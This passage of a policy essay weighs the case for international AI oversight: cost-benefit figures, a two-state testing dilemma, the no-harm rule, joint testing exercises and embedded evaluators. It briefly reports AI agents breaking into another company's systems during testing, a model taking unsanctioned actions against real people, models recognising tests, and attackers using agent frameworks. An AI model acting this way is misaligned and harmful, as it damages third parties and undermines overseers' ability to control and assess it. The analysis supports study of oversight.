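A simple way to look for common ground is to compare a measure's cost with its expected benefit at both probabilities in the table. Suppose testing removes a tenth of the risk and saving a life is worth $10 million, Jones's figure. Each expected death in the table then justifies spending up to $1 million. A testing programme with a one-off cost of $100 million would be worthwhile in all six cases, since even the smallest benefit is $131 million. A programme with a one-off cost of $10 billion would be worthwhile at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe with any of the discount rates, but never at 0.01 per cent.

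The result depends heavily on how well testing works. If testing removed only a thousandth of the risk, the $100 million programme would still pass at the higher probability but fail at the lower one. The effectiveness of a cheap measure can therefore matter as much as the probability of the catastrophe.

Some measures do not depend on such a calculation because they would be useful even if no catastrophe were coming. These "no regret" policies, as Narayanan and Kapoor call them, include funding research on AI's risks, requiring developers to be open about what they build, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents, hiring technical experts into government and increasing international cooperation on AI. In November 2025 the two published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the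 world within a decade. Both groups support transparency, independent audits and building governments' ability to follow what AI companies are doing, and both oppose letting AI systems control critical infrastructure by themselves.

Many of these measures would also produce evidence, which makes them a sensible response to the UN panel's dilemma. Incident reports would show whether newer models break rules less often, and independent audits would reduce governments' dependence on what companies choose to disclose. Joint testing of frontier models could do the same if it is cheap, quick and informative. Licences for all powerful models, or a ban on publishing weights, would be much more burdensome and are hard to justify if the estimated risk is low.

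Governments could also agree now on stricter rules that would apply only once a model reached a capability threshold. This could suit both people who think the danger is remote, who would expect the rules never to take effect, and people who think it is near, who would have the rules ready in time. But governments would have to define a threshold that testers can recognise, and the panel found that AI's abilities are already advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

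## Why national rules might not be enough

A government can set capability thresholds, require incident reports and test models without other countries' agreement. California and New York passed their laws on catastrophic risk without a treaty. The case for international oversight therefore also depends on premise 4, that the harm would cross borders and that national rules alone would not prevent it.

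People who argue that national rules might not be enough often fail to distinguish three claims: that the effects of an AI disaster would spread between countries, that developers could move to states with lax rules, and that rivalry discourages each state from regulating alone. The first is the easiest to show, but it does not show who should make the rules, because if every dangerous model came from one country, a domestic law there could protect the whole world.

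### Cyberattacks by AI agents in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was still warning of an "unprecedented rise" in attacks in the coming months, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

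On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using software frameworks that direct AI agents through a break-in, which security staff had built to test their own organisations' defences. The attackers combined these frameworks with cheap, capable open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission.

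In a single attack of this kind, a programmer in one country could publish the framework, a company in a second could release the model, and someone in a third could use both against a victim in a fourth. The victim's government would have no direct authority over the programmer, the company or the attacker. A law requiring British developers to test their models would not stop an attacker who downloaded a foreign one.

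But the NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. So organisations that do the basics of security well would be much safer, and a government can promote good security within its own country. These attacks were also far smaller than catastrophic harm, so they are much better evidence of how AI-enabled harm spreads than of how bad it could become.

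Loss of control can cross borders too. In the exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a model built in California took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. A pandemic started with AI's help would probably spread furthest. Many other harms, such as those from a biased hiring system, stay mostly within one country, and premise 4 gives no reason to regulate them internationally.

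### Moving to a laxer country

There is little evidence that frontier developers would move abroad to escape safety rules. Building a frontier model takes energy, computing power, data, skilled staff and capital, and Stauffacher (2026) finds in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have all five. A developer that left would have to find all five elsewhere. (Stauffacher prepared the paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva with help from Anthropic's Claude.)

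A developer that moves abroad might not escape national rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that "middle powers", states that do not lead in AI but have valuable markets, could admit only AI agents that comply with certain standards. Such a rule would apply wherever the developer was based. It would work less well against a model that anyone can download, because there may be no seller to exclude.

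Models cross borders much more easily than companies do. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in any country can run the model and remove its safeguards. Stauffacher also warns that capable models increasingly run outside large data centres, which weakens oversight that depends on monitoring those centres. A country with strict rules for its own developers could therefore face similar models from abroad within months, even if none of its companies left.

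### Two states and a test

Rivalry is the most important of the three claims, and a small example shows when it matters. Suppose two states can each test their frontier models or skip testing. Skipping gains a state 4 units, because its companies release products sooner, but adds a risk that takes 3 units from each of the two states. The table shows what one state ends up with.

| | The other state tests | The other state skips |
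|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | 0 | −3 |
| **It skips** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 |

Each state does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the other tests and −2 instead of −3 if the other skips. Both therefore skip and end up at −2, though both would be at 0 if they had tested. Economists call the loss that each imposes on the other an *externality*, meaning one that falls on someone who did not make the decision. Neither state can fix this with its own law, because a state that tests alone ends up at −3. An agreement that both kept would leave each 2 units better off.

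If the harm that one state's skipping does to each state rises from 3 to 5, both states will test out of self-interest, even though each could now do more harm to its neighbour. When the other state tests, skipping brings 4 − 5 = −1, compared with 0 from testing. When the other state skips, skipping brings 4 − 10 = −6, compared with −5 from testing.

With a gain of 4, the two states face this dilemma only if the harm to each is between 2 and 4. Below 2, both do better if neither tests. The range widens as more states become able to build frontier models, because their risks add up. With twenty such states, the dilemma begins at 0.2.

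The externality argument is therefore strongest for middling harms, such as a wave of cyberattacks from which the state responsible loses less than it gains by being first. It is weaker for the gravest harms, because human extinction would also destroy the country whose government helped to cause it.

A government might still skip the test if it thinks the disaster very unlikely. Suppose each state would lose 500 units in a catastrophe. If a government thinks skipping adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, its expected loss is 5 units, so it tests. At 0.6 per cent the expected loss is 3, and the government faces the dilemma again. At 0.2 per cent the expected loss is 1, so the government would expect both states to gain from skipping and would see no reason to sign an agreement. For such harms the main obstacle may be disagreement about probability, and shared evidence could do more good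 than penalties.

Rivalry can also cause trouble when both governments fear the catastrophe. If the cost stays at 5 but a state that tests while its rival skips loses another 2 by falling behind, testing is still best when the rival tests. When the rival skips, however, testing now brings −7 and skipping brings −6. Each government will therefore test only if it is confident that the other will, and both could skip. They would need a way to check on each other more than they would need to be persuaded of the danger.

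Real states deal with one another for years, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round because each can stop testing if it finds that the other has stopped. This works only if they can observe each other's behaviour and survive the first failure.

### How much risk American security experts would accept

A survey published in September 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, offers some evidence about how officials weigh leadership against catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 specialists, 87 per cent of whom were serving or had served in the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July, before most of that summer's AI incidents became public.

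*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey in which 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. Respondents also said how high a risk of catastrophe would be tolerable in exchange for leading the world in AI. Thirty-five per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, while 26 per cent set it at 5 per cent or higher, including 12 per cent who set it at 20 per cent or higher. Another 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a figure.

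The institute's headline finding is that 61 per cent thought the risk was at or above the level they would accept. That is about 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or 31 per cent of everyone surveyed. The 61 per cent includes 16 per cent whose two answers fell in the same range, and who may have thought the risk was just acceptable. The other 45 per cent clearly put the risk above their own limit.

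The sample has other weaknesses. The institute recruited through professional networks, and 111 of the 350 people it invited took part, so people already worried about AI may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey. All the participants were based in the United States, so the survey did not measure what officials in Beijing would accept.

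The risk these experts estimated comes from AI everywhere, so American restraint would remove only part of it. In the example above, a state that tests while its rival skips still suffers a loss of 3. Someone could consistently think the danger intolerable and still want the United States to stay ahead, so the result does not prove that these experts want their country to slow down. Respondents were divided on the balance between speed and safety: 38 per cent wanted an even balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed.

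Their views on remedies are also mixed. About three-quarters rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, but only 44 per cent rated international coordination as effective, the lowest score of any safeguard. Yet 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 per cent were opposed. They seem to regard international agreements as desirable but unreliable, as one might expect of people who see a dilemma and doubt that the other side will cooperate.

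### The duty not to harm other states

International law already limits what a state may allow on its territory. In the 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. A company owned the smelter, but the United States took the matter up with Canada, and in 1935 the two governments agreed to let a tribunal decide.

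The tribunal's 1941 ruling, available online as the *Trail Smelter Arbitral Tribunal Decision* (2017), held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another. The rule applied only when the injury had serious consequences and the evidence for it was "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, imposed controls on how the plant operated, and required compensation for any future damage. It had no earlier international cases on air pollution to follow, so it drew on disputes between American states.

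Lawyers now call this the *no-harm rule*, and it covers much more than fumes. For example, Miller (2023) uses the case in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* to examine what responsibility China might bear for COVID-19. The fullest general version of the rule is *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. The United Nations General Assembly only took note of the articles, so they are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice had already recognised the underlying duty in 1996.

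The rule suits AI well in several ways. It applies to lawful activities, and the two states need not share a border. It expressly includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", so a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe would not be too small to count. A state must exercise *due diligence*, which means taking all appropriate measures to prevent the harm but not guaranteeing success. It must also look for dangerous activities rather than wait to learn of them.

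A state also cannot excuse itself by pointing to its own weak laws. In a nineteenth-century dispute over the warship *Alabama*, Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal objected that a state must amend its laws when they are insufficient. After a chemical spill by the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

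The Commission's requirement that the harm result from an activity's "physical consequences" fits AI worst. The Commission added this requirement to exclude harm from economic and social policies, and it would probably also exclude much of the gradual disruption that Kasirzadeh describes. In the Commission's example, it includes the risk that a weapons store explodes by accident but excludes the possibility that someone uses the weapons in a war, because that depends on a further decision. An AI system that escapes control resembles the accidental explosion, while deliberate misuse resembles the war. Neither comparison is reliable, because software is not explosive and does its damage through other people's machines.

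Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that the customary rule is wider than the Commission's draft and covers at least some non-physical harm. They apply it to AI-enabled disinformation and the theft of private data, and say due diligence may require measures such as testing and impact assessments. Just Security, a legal website, takes a similar view of AI agents but says only that international law "arguably" imposes such a duty, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse.

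Even on a generous reading, the rule would be a poor safeguard against catastrophe. Coco and Dias say that a state breaches it only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim, so it would be useless after human extinction and of little use after ten million deaths. States likely to be harmed have a right to be consulted about the risk but cannot veto the activity. The Trail tribunal could rule only because both governments had agreed to create it, and nothing obliges the United States or China to accept one for AI.

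In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they argue, it already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk before any harm occurs. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, so a government that didn't want to regulate could easily dispute that the principle requires it to.

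The no-harm rule might be most useful in the more modest role of reinforcing standards that states have already agreed on. According to the International Law Commission, states must pass national laws that incorporate accepted international standards, and those standards help to determine whether a state has been careful enough. If governments agreed on how to test frontier models, a state that let its companies skip the tests would find it harder to claim it had done its duty.

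### The case for acting nationally first

The concentration of AI development is also the best argument against premise 4. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel, says that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow the technology down. If so, good laws in those few countries could cover nearly every frontier model without the consent of about 190 other countries.

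A host government can also act quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the United States used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No international body could have done that. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the UN's new arrangements for AI do not come up for review until 2027 or 2028.

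However, the directive restricted foreigners, so it is weak evidence that a host government would restrain its own companies to protect people abroad. The earlier cost calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people, spread evenly across the world. At $10 million a life and without discounting, a testing programme that removes a tenth of that risk is worth $1 billion to humanity. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so it is worth only about $40 million to them. If the programme cost $100 million, a government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would refuse to fund it. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent, the benefit to Americans alone would be about $4 billion, and the same government should pay for the programme even without a treaty.

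Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that countries should do what they can at national level and that the UN should concentrate on problems that spill across borders. Her example is detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, which would save every country from building its own monitoring system. Stauffacher similarly wants binding international rules only for extreme risks that cross borders, and adds that differences between national laws help to show which approaches work.

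The other main objection is that restraint could let a rival take the lead. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. A month's delay matters more to a country that is only slightly ahead. People who trust their own government more than its rival might also think the world would be safer if their government stayed ahead.

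A country would lose far less of its lead by requiring a few weeks of testing than by halting development for several years. A lead is also worth less if the leading model does not reliably obey its owners. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers while OpenAI was testing them, so the host country's businesses can be among the first victims.

The worry about rivals also counts against the view that domestic law would be enough. If acting alone would give a competitor the lead, a host government has a reason not to pass strict laws, which is premise 4. Some people in the industry have drawn this conclusion. In August 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed Amodei's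 call to "pace the frontier", though Stokel-Walker notes that they have not helped work out the details. A company gives up little by supporting a slowdown that would also bind its competitors.

A person can consistently hold both objections if a country would lose little ground to its rival by testing models at home but much more by acting on a bad result. If a test found something dangerous, the government would have to decide whether to hold back a valuable model while its rival released a similar one. An agreement between host states would be most useful at that point, provided they trusted the tests.

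## What safety testing can show about future harm

Premise 5 is that international testing would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured by how much, and even perfect cooperation between states would not help if the tests could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

### The steps of a safety test

Testers first choose a specific threat, because "is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. They might worry, for example, that a model could help a lone criminal break into hospital networks. They then set a capability threshold, such as the model completing, without help, an attack that would take a skilled professional a week. They should set it before they see any results, since a developer with a finished model has a strong motive to decide that the model falls just below it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet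 Conference, also recommends setting thresholds in advance for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse.

Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they build tasks that stand in for the attack. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a practice system. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. British, EU and Australian testers tested two openly released models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench set and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle.

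The next step is *elicitation*, getting the best performance out of the model, as a determined attacker would. A single attempt is often not enough. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others. It also gave up in about 40 per cent of its failed runs. Model E seldom gave up, but in about 81 per cent of its failures on Cybench it used up its allowance of *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Doubling the allowance made almost no difference, so a better strategy would probably have helped Model E more than extra tokens.

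A low score can result from a faulty test rather than a weak model. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Raising the *temperature*, which makes output more random, lowered Model E's success rate but hardly affected Model F's. (The closing advice in the same document names the two models the other way round.) Rewording the instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. The choice of puzzle set had by far the largest effect, so whoever picks the tasks has great influence over the score.

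Someone has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or hold it back. A threshold is supposed to make this decision easier, but people may disagree about whether a model has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

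### What a pass shows

A single success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one. If a model fails ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A model with a 1 per cent success rate would fail all ten attempts about 90 per cent of the time, yet an attacker who could make 300 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. More attempts reduce the uncertainty, but only for the tasks that the testers thought of. The result may also no longer hold if someone retrains the model, removes its safeguards or connects it to better tools.

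Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may recognise the test. In the same international exercise, an agent agreed to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American Social Security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might or might not have refused if it had believed the request was real. Models also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as they did during Anthropic's tests that summer. The UK AI Security Institute finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

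Critics worry that tests give false assurance. Suppose that ten of every hundred models are dangerous and a test catches eight of them. Testing then reduces the number of dangerous models released from ten to two. But if developers drop other precautions because they rely on the test, and each missed model does more than five times the damage it would otherwise have done, testing increases the total damage. So a government should not treat a passed test as a substitute for monitoring or security.

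The example assumes that the testers know how many dangerous models they miss, but for loss of control they don't. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

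### Models that do not exist yet

Safety tests can only examine existing models, but the argument for oversight is largely about systems that nobody has built. If testers find in 2026 that a model cannot design a pathogen, they have learned almost nothing about what a model will be able to do in 2040.

A reassuring test result can be a poor predictor of how the next model will behave. Canadian testers in the joint exercise found that agents were better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages when working in Farsi than in English. But the agents also often failed to operate their tools in Farsi. The testers concluded that the agents were less able to follow the hidden instructions, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. Greater capability does not always reduce safety, however. When South Korean testers compared larger and smaller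 models, the larger ones generally behaved more safely, with one exception in the fraud tasks.

Supporters of testing have three replies. One is that repeated tests reveal trends. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 studying how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

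A government that had expected ten years to prepare would want to know this. But the estimate is very uncertain even for a single company over a single year, and it covers only what models can do, which is just part of the risk. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Trends are useful for anticipating the next model or two, but much less useful for anticipating the decades when, according to premise 2, most of the danger lies.

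The second reply is that capability thresholds make forecasting unnecessary, because the agreed duties begin whenever a model reaches a threshold. Governments need only test often enough to notice. This works if the threshold leaves a margin for progress between tests. The length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to the UN panel, so it grows about three to eight times in a year. With annual tests, the warning threshold for such tasks would have to be at most an eighth of the dangerous level to allow for the faster rate.

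One complaint about safety tests is that they lag behind models. If several governments spend a year agreeing on a set of tasks, those tasks may be easy for the newest models by the time testing begins. The results may still show that all of those models have crossed a threshold.

The third reply is that it takes years to build the capacity to test. Governments need specialists, secure computers and tasks that have not leaked into training data. Qiao and colleagues used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were by the end of August 2026. Most had reasonably good institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Testers can't be hired quickly in an emergency. That is a strong reason to start training them early, even for someone who thinks the danger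 is remote, but it is not evidence that their tests will work.

### The International Network's joint exercises

Government testing bodies have practised working together since 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first trial on a single model in November 2024, before the Network's opening meeting in San Francisco. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise in February 2025 that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

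The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission took part. The cybersecurity puzzles made up one half of the exercise. Singapore led the other half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

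Some of these tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a hidden risk. For example, a user might ask the agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contained a password. The testers had written imitation tools, so no real money or data moved. Native speakers and two other AI models judged whether each response was safe, so that the testers could see how closely the people and the models agreed.

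| | Lowest of the nine languages | Highest of the nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, larger agent | 33% | 57% |
| Pass rate, smaller agent | 14% | 35% |
| Larger AI judge disagreed with people | 15% | 36% |
| Smaller AI judge disagreed with people | 23% | 41% |

These pass rates are lower than in the Network's previous exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation and the best scores reached about 99 per cent. But Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks. The agents also did harm less often than the figures suggest, because an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or could not complete one for technical reasons. Technical failures affected about 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English. The testers also deliberately used few of the safeguards that a commercial product might have.

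No language was consistently safest. The larger agent did better in English than in French, while the smaller one passed 35 per cent of tasks in French and 24 per cent in English. With 156 tasks and one run of each, random variation can shift a pass rate near 50 per cent by about eight percentage points either way, so many of the smaller differences between languages may be due to chance.

The disagreements between human and AI judges are more troubling. Testers increasingly need AI judges because people cannot read every transcript. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, though stricter in Mandarin. They disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's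 data to a doctor without removing the name.

The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and they did. But the tests covered fraud and leaked passwords, which are present harms, and the models are identified only by letter. Neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, is listed as a participant, although the testers used an American government agency's version of the Cybench puzzles. The exercise shows that nine testing bodies can run a test together, but not whether they could do so with a dangerous and commercially valuable model.

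### Outside evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) objects to the usual practice of testing only the final version of a model shortly before release. A model can do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine. Apollo, a testing organisation, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It had an interest in saying so, because it was trying to become one of those evaluators, but the Hugging Face example supports its point. An international agreement that covered only testing before release would have missed that incident.

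Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already set a partial precedent by giving METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-member team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety but wanted outsiders to see it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication, though the company did not remove anything.

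Anthropic can still require redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it said that much of the missing evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

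OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

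Transluce has six weeks for its pilot assessment at OpenAI and takes no payment from the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it, so the public will learn nothing from the pilot about the kind of model in Apollo's argument. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

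OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

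A more basic objection is that an evaluator that needs a company's permission to operate cannot regulate that company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that its staff are socially too close to people at AI companies, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges the social ties, but it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which suggests that it is willing to publish unwelcome judgements. Gyges is right about authority, because METR can report that a model looks dangerous but cannot stop anyone from using it.

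### Harms that no single model causes

Some harms depend on how many people use a model and for what. For example, hiring software might wrongly reject 5 per cent of good applicants. If fifty employers use fifty unrelated systems with that error rate, an applicant rejected by one will probably succeed elsewhere. If all fifty use the same system, the same people may be rejected everywhere. A test of the software would show a 5 per cent error rate in both cases.

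Safety tests cannot reproduce thirty years of a society's dependence on AI, so they could miss much of the gradual disruption that Kasirzadeh describes. Qiao and colleagues also point out that risks arise from organisations and social networks as well as from a model's output. Testers could partly address this by studying how several agents behave together, but governments would still need to monitor AI after its release and collect incident reports to notice slower harms. Testing can still be useful against a cyberattack or a pathogen.

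### What international testing adds

Joint international testing is worthwhile only if it offers something other than speed or access. A national institute can usually act faster than an international group, and evaluators inside a company can see more than either.

International testing can add expertise that no single country has. It took Farsi speakers to discover that the agents seemed safe in Farsi mostly because they were incompetent. Kenya contributed its own fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. This kind of help matters most for harms that depend on language and local custom, and less for biological weapons, where a few specialists may be enough and sharing the test tasks widely could be dangerous.

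Another benefit of common tests is that their results can be compared. Two governments that test the same model with different tasks may reach different conclusions and have no way to tell who is right. Qiao and colleagues, who include researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can interpret and review the evidence. Common tests would also help when two states each skip testing for fear that the other will. If both published results from an agreed test, each would have some reason to believe that the other was being careful, although either could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it was using.

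Confidentiality is a harder problem. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers because competitors might use it, and the same evidence would be just as useful to a rival government. An international body could see everything and risk leaks, or see only summaries and have to trust the company or state that supplied them. The joint exercises avoided this choice by concentrating on methods, which countries can share at much less risk, and by using only openly released models in the cybersecurity half. Common methods would let each country test its own developers' models in a way that others could understand, but other countries would still need a way to check that the tests were done honestly.

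## Forms of international oversight and the objections to them

Other countries can rely on a state's safety tests only if they can tell that it ran them honestly. Proposals for international oversight differ in how they try to provide that assurance and in how much they require of the states that join. The table lists six forms, from least to most binding.

| Form | What a member state must do | Nearest example in late 2026 |
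|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Help pay for it and let it publish | The UN panel |
| Common standards and incident reports | Warn others of serious incidents | The US–China alert channel |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Accept other members' results | None, though joint exercises come close |
| Framework convention | Accept principles and keep negotiating | Singapore's proposal |
| Inspecting agency | Admit inspectors to data centres | None for AI |
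| Halt to development | Stop large training runs and some research | A draft treaty from 2025 |

### A scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments can discuss the panel's findings. Neither can examine a company's model or issue binding orders. Chatham House, a London research institute, acknowledges the UN's considerable efforts but argues that the organisation generally cannot override governments on technology, and that its habit of deciding by consensus risks limiting agreements to the little that all members will accept.

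A panel can bring governments' estimates of the danger closer together, though it does not prevent any harm by itself. This matters because a government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to sign anything stronger. Supporting a panel requires accepting almost none of the six premises, since people have as much reason to want one whether they expect the experts to find little danger or a lot. The panel can also work fairly quickly. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel had published an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face by the time the General Assembly opened in September.

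There are reasons to doubt the panel's independence. Governments decided what it may study and excluded military AI. One of its members, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Bengio, its co-chair, told reporters in July that making recommendations would politicise the panel. But in September, at the UN Security Council, he called for frontier AI to be licensed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He may have been speaking for himself, but governments that dislike licensing could easily take his view for the panel's.

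All 40 members of the panel had to agree on its report, so no single employer or opinion could easily determine the result. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would also deprive the panel of people with first-hand knowledge of the newest models. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to discount individual members' recommendations than the report itself. The panel would lose little by barring its co-chairs from campaigning for particular policies, and such a rule would remove much of the doubt.

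### Common standards and incident reports

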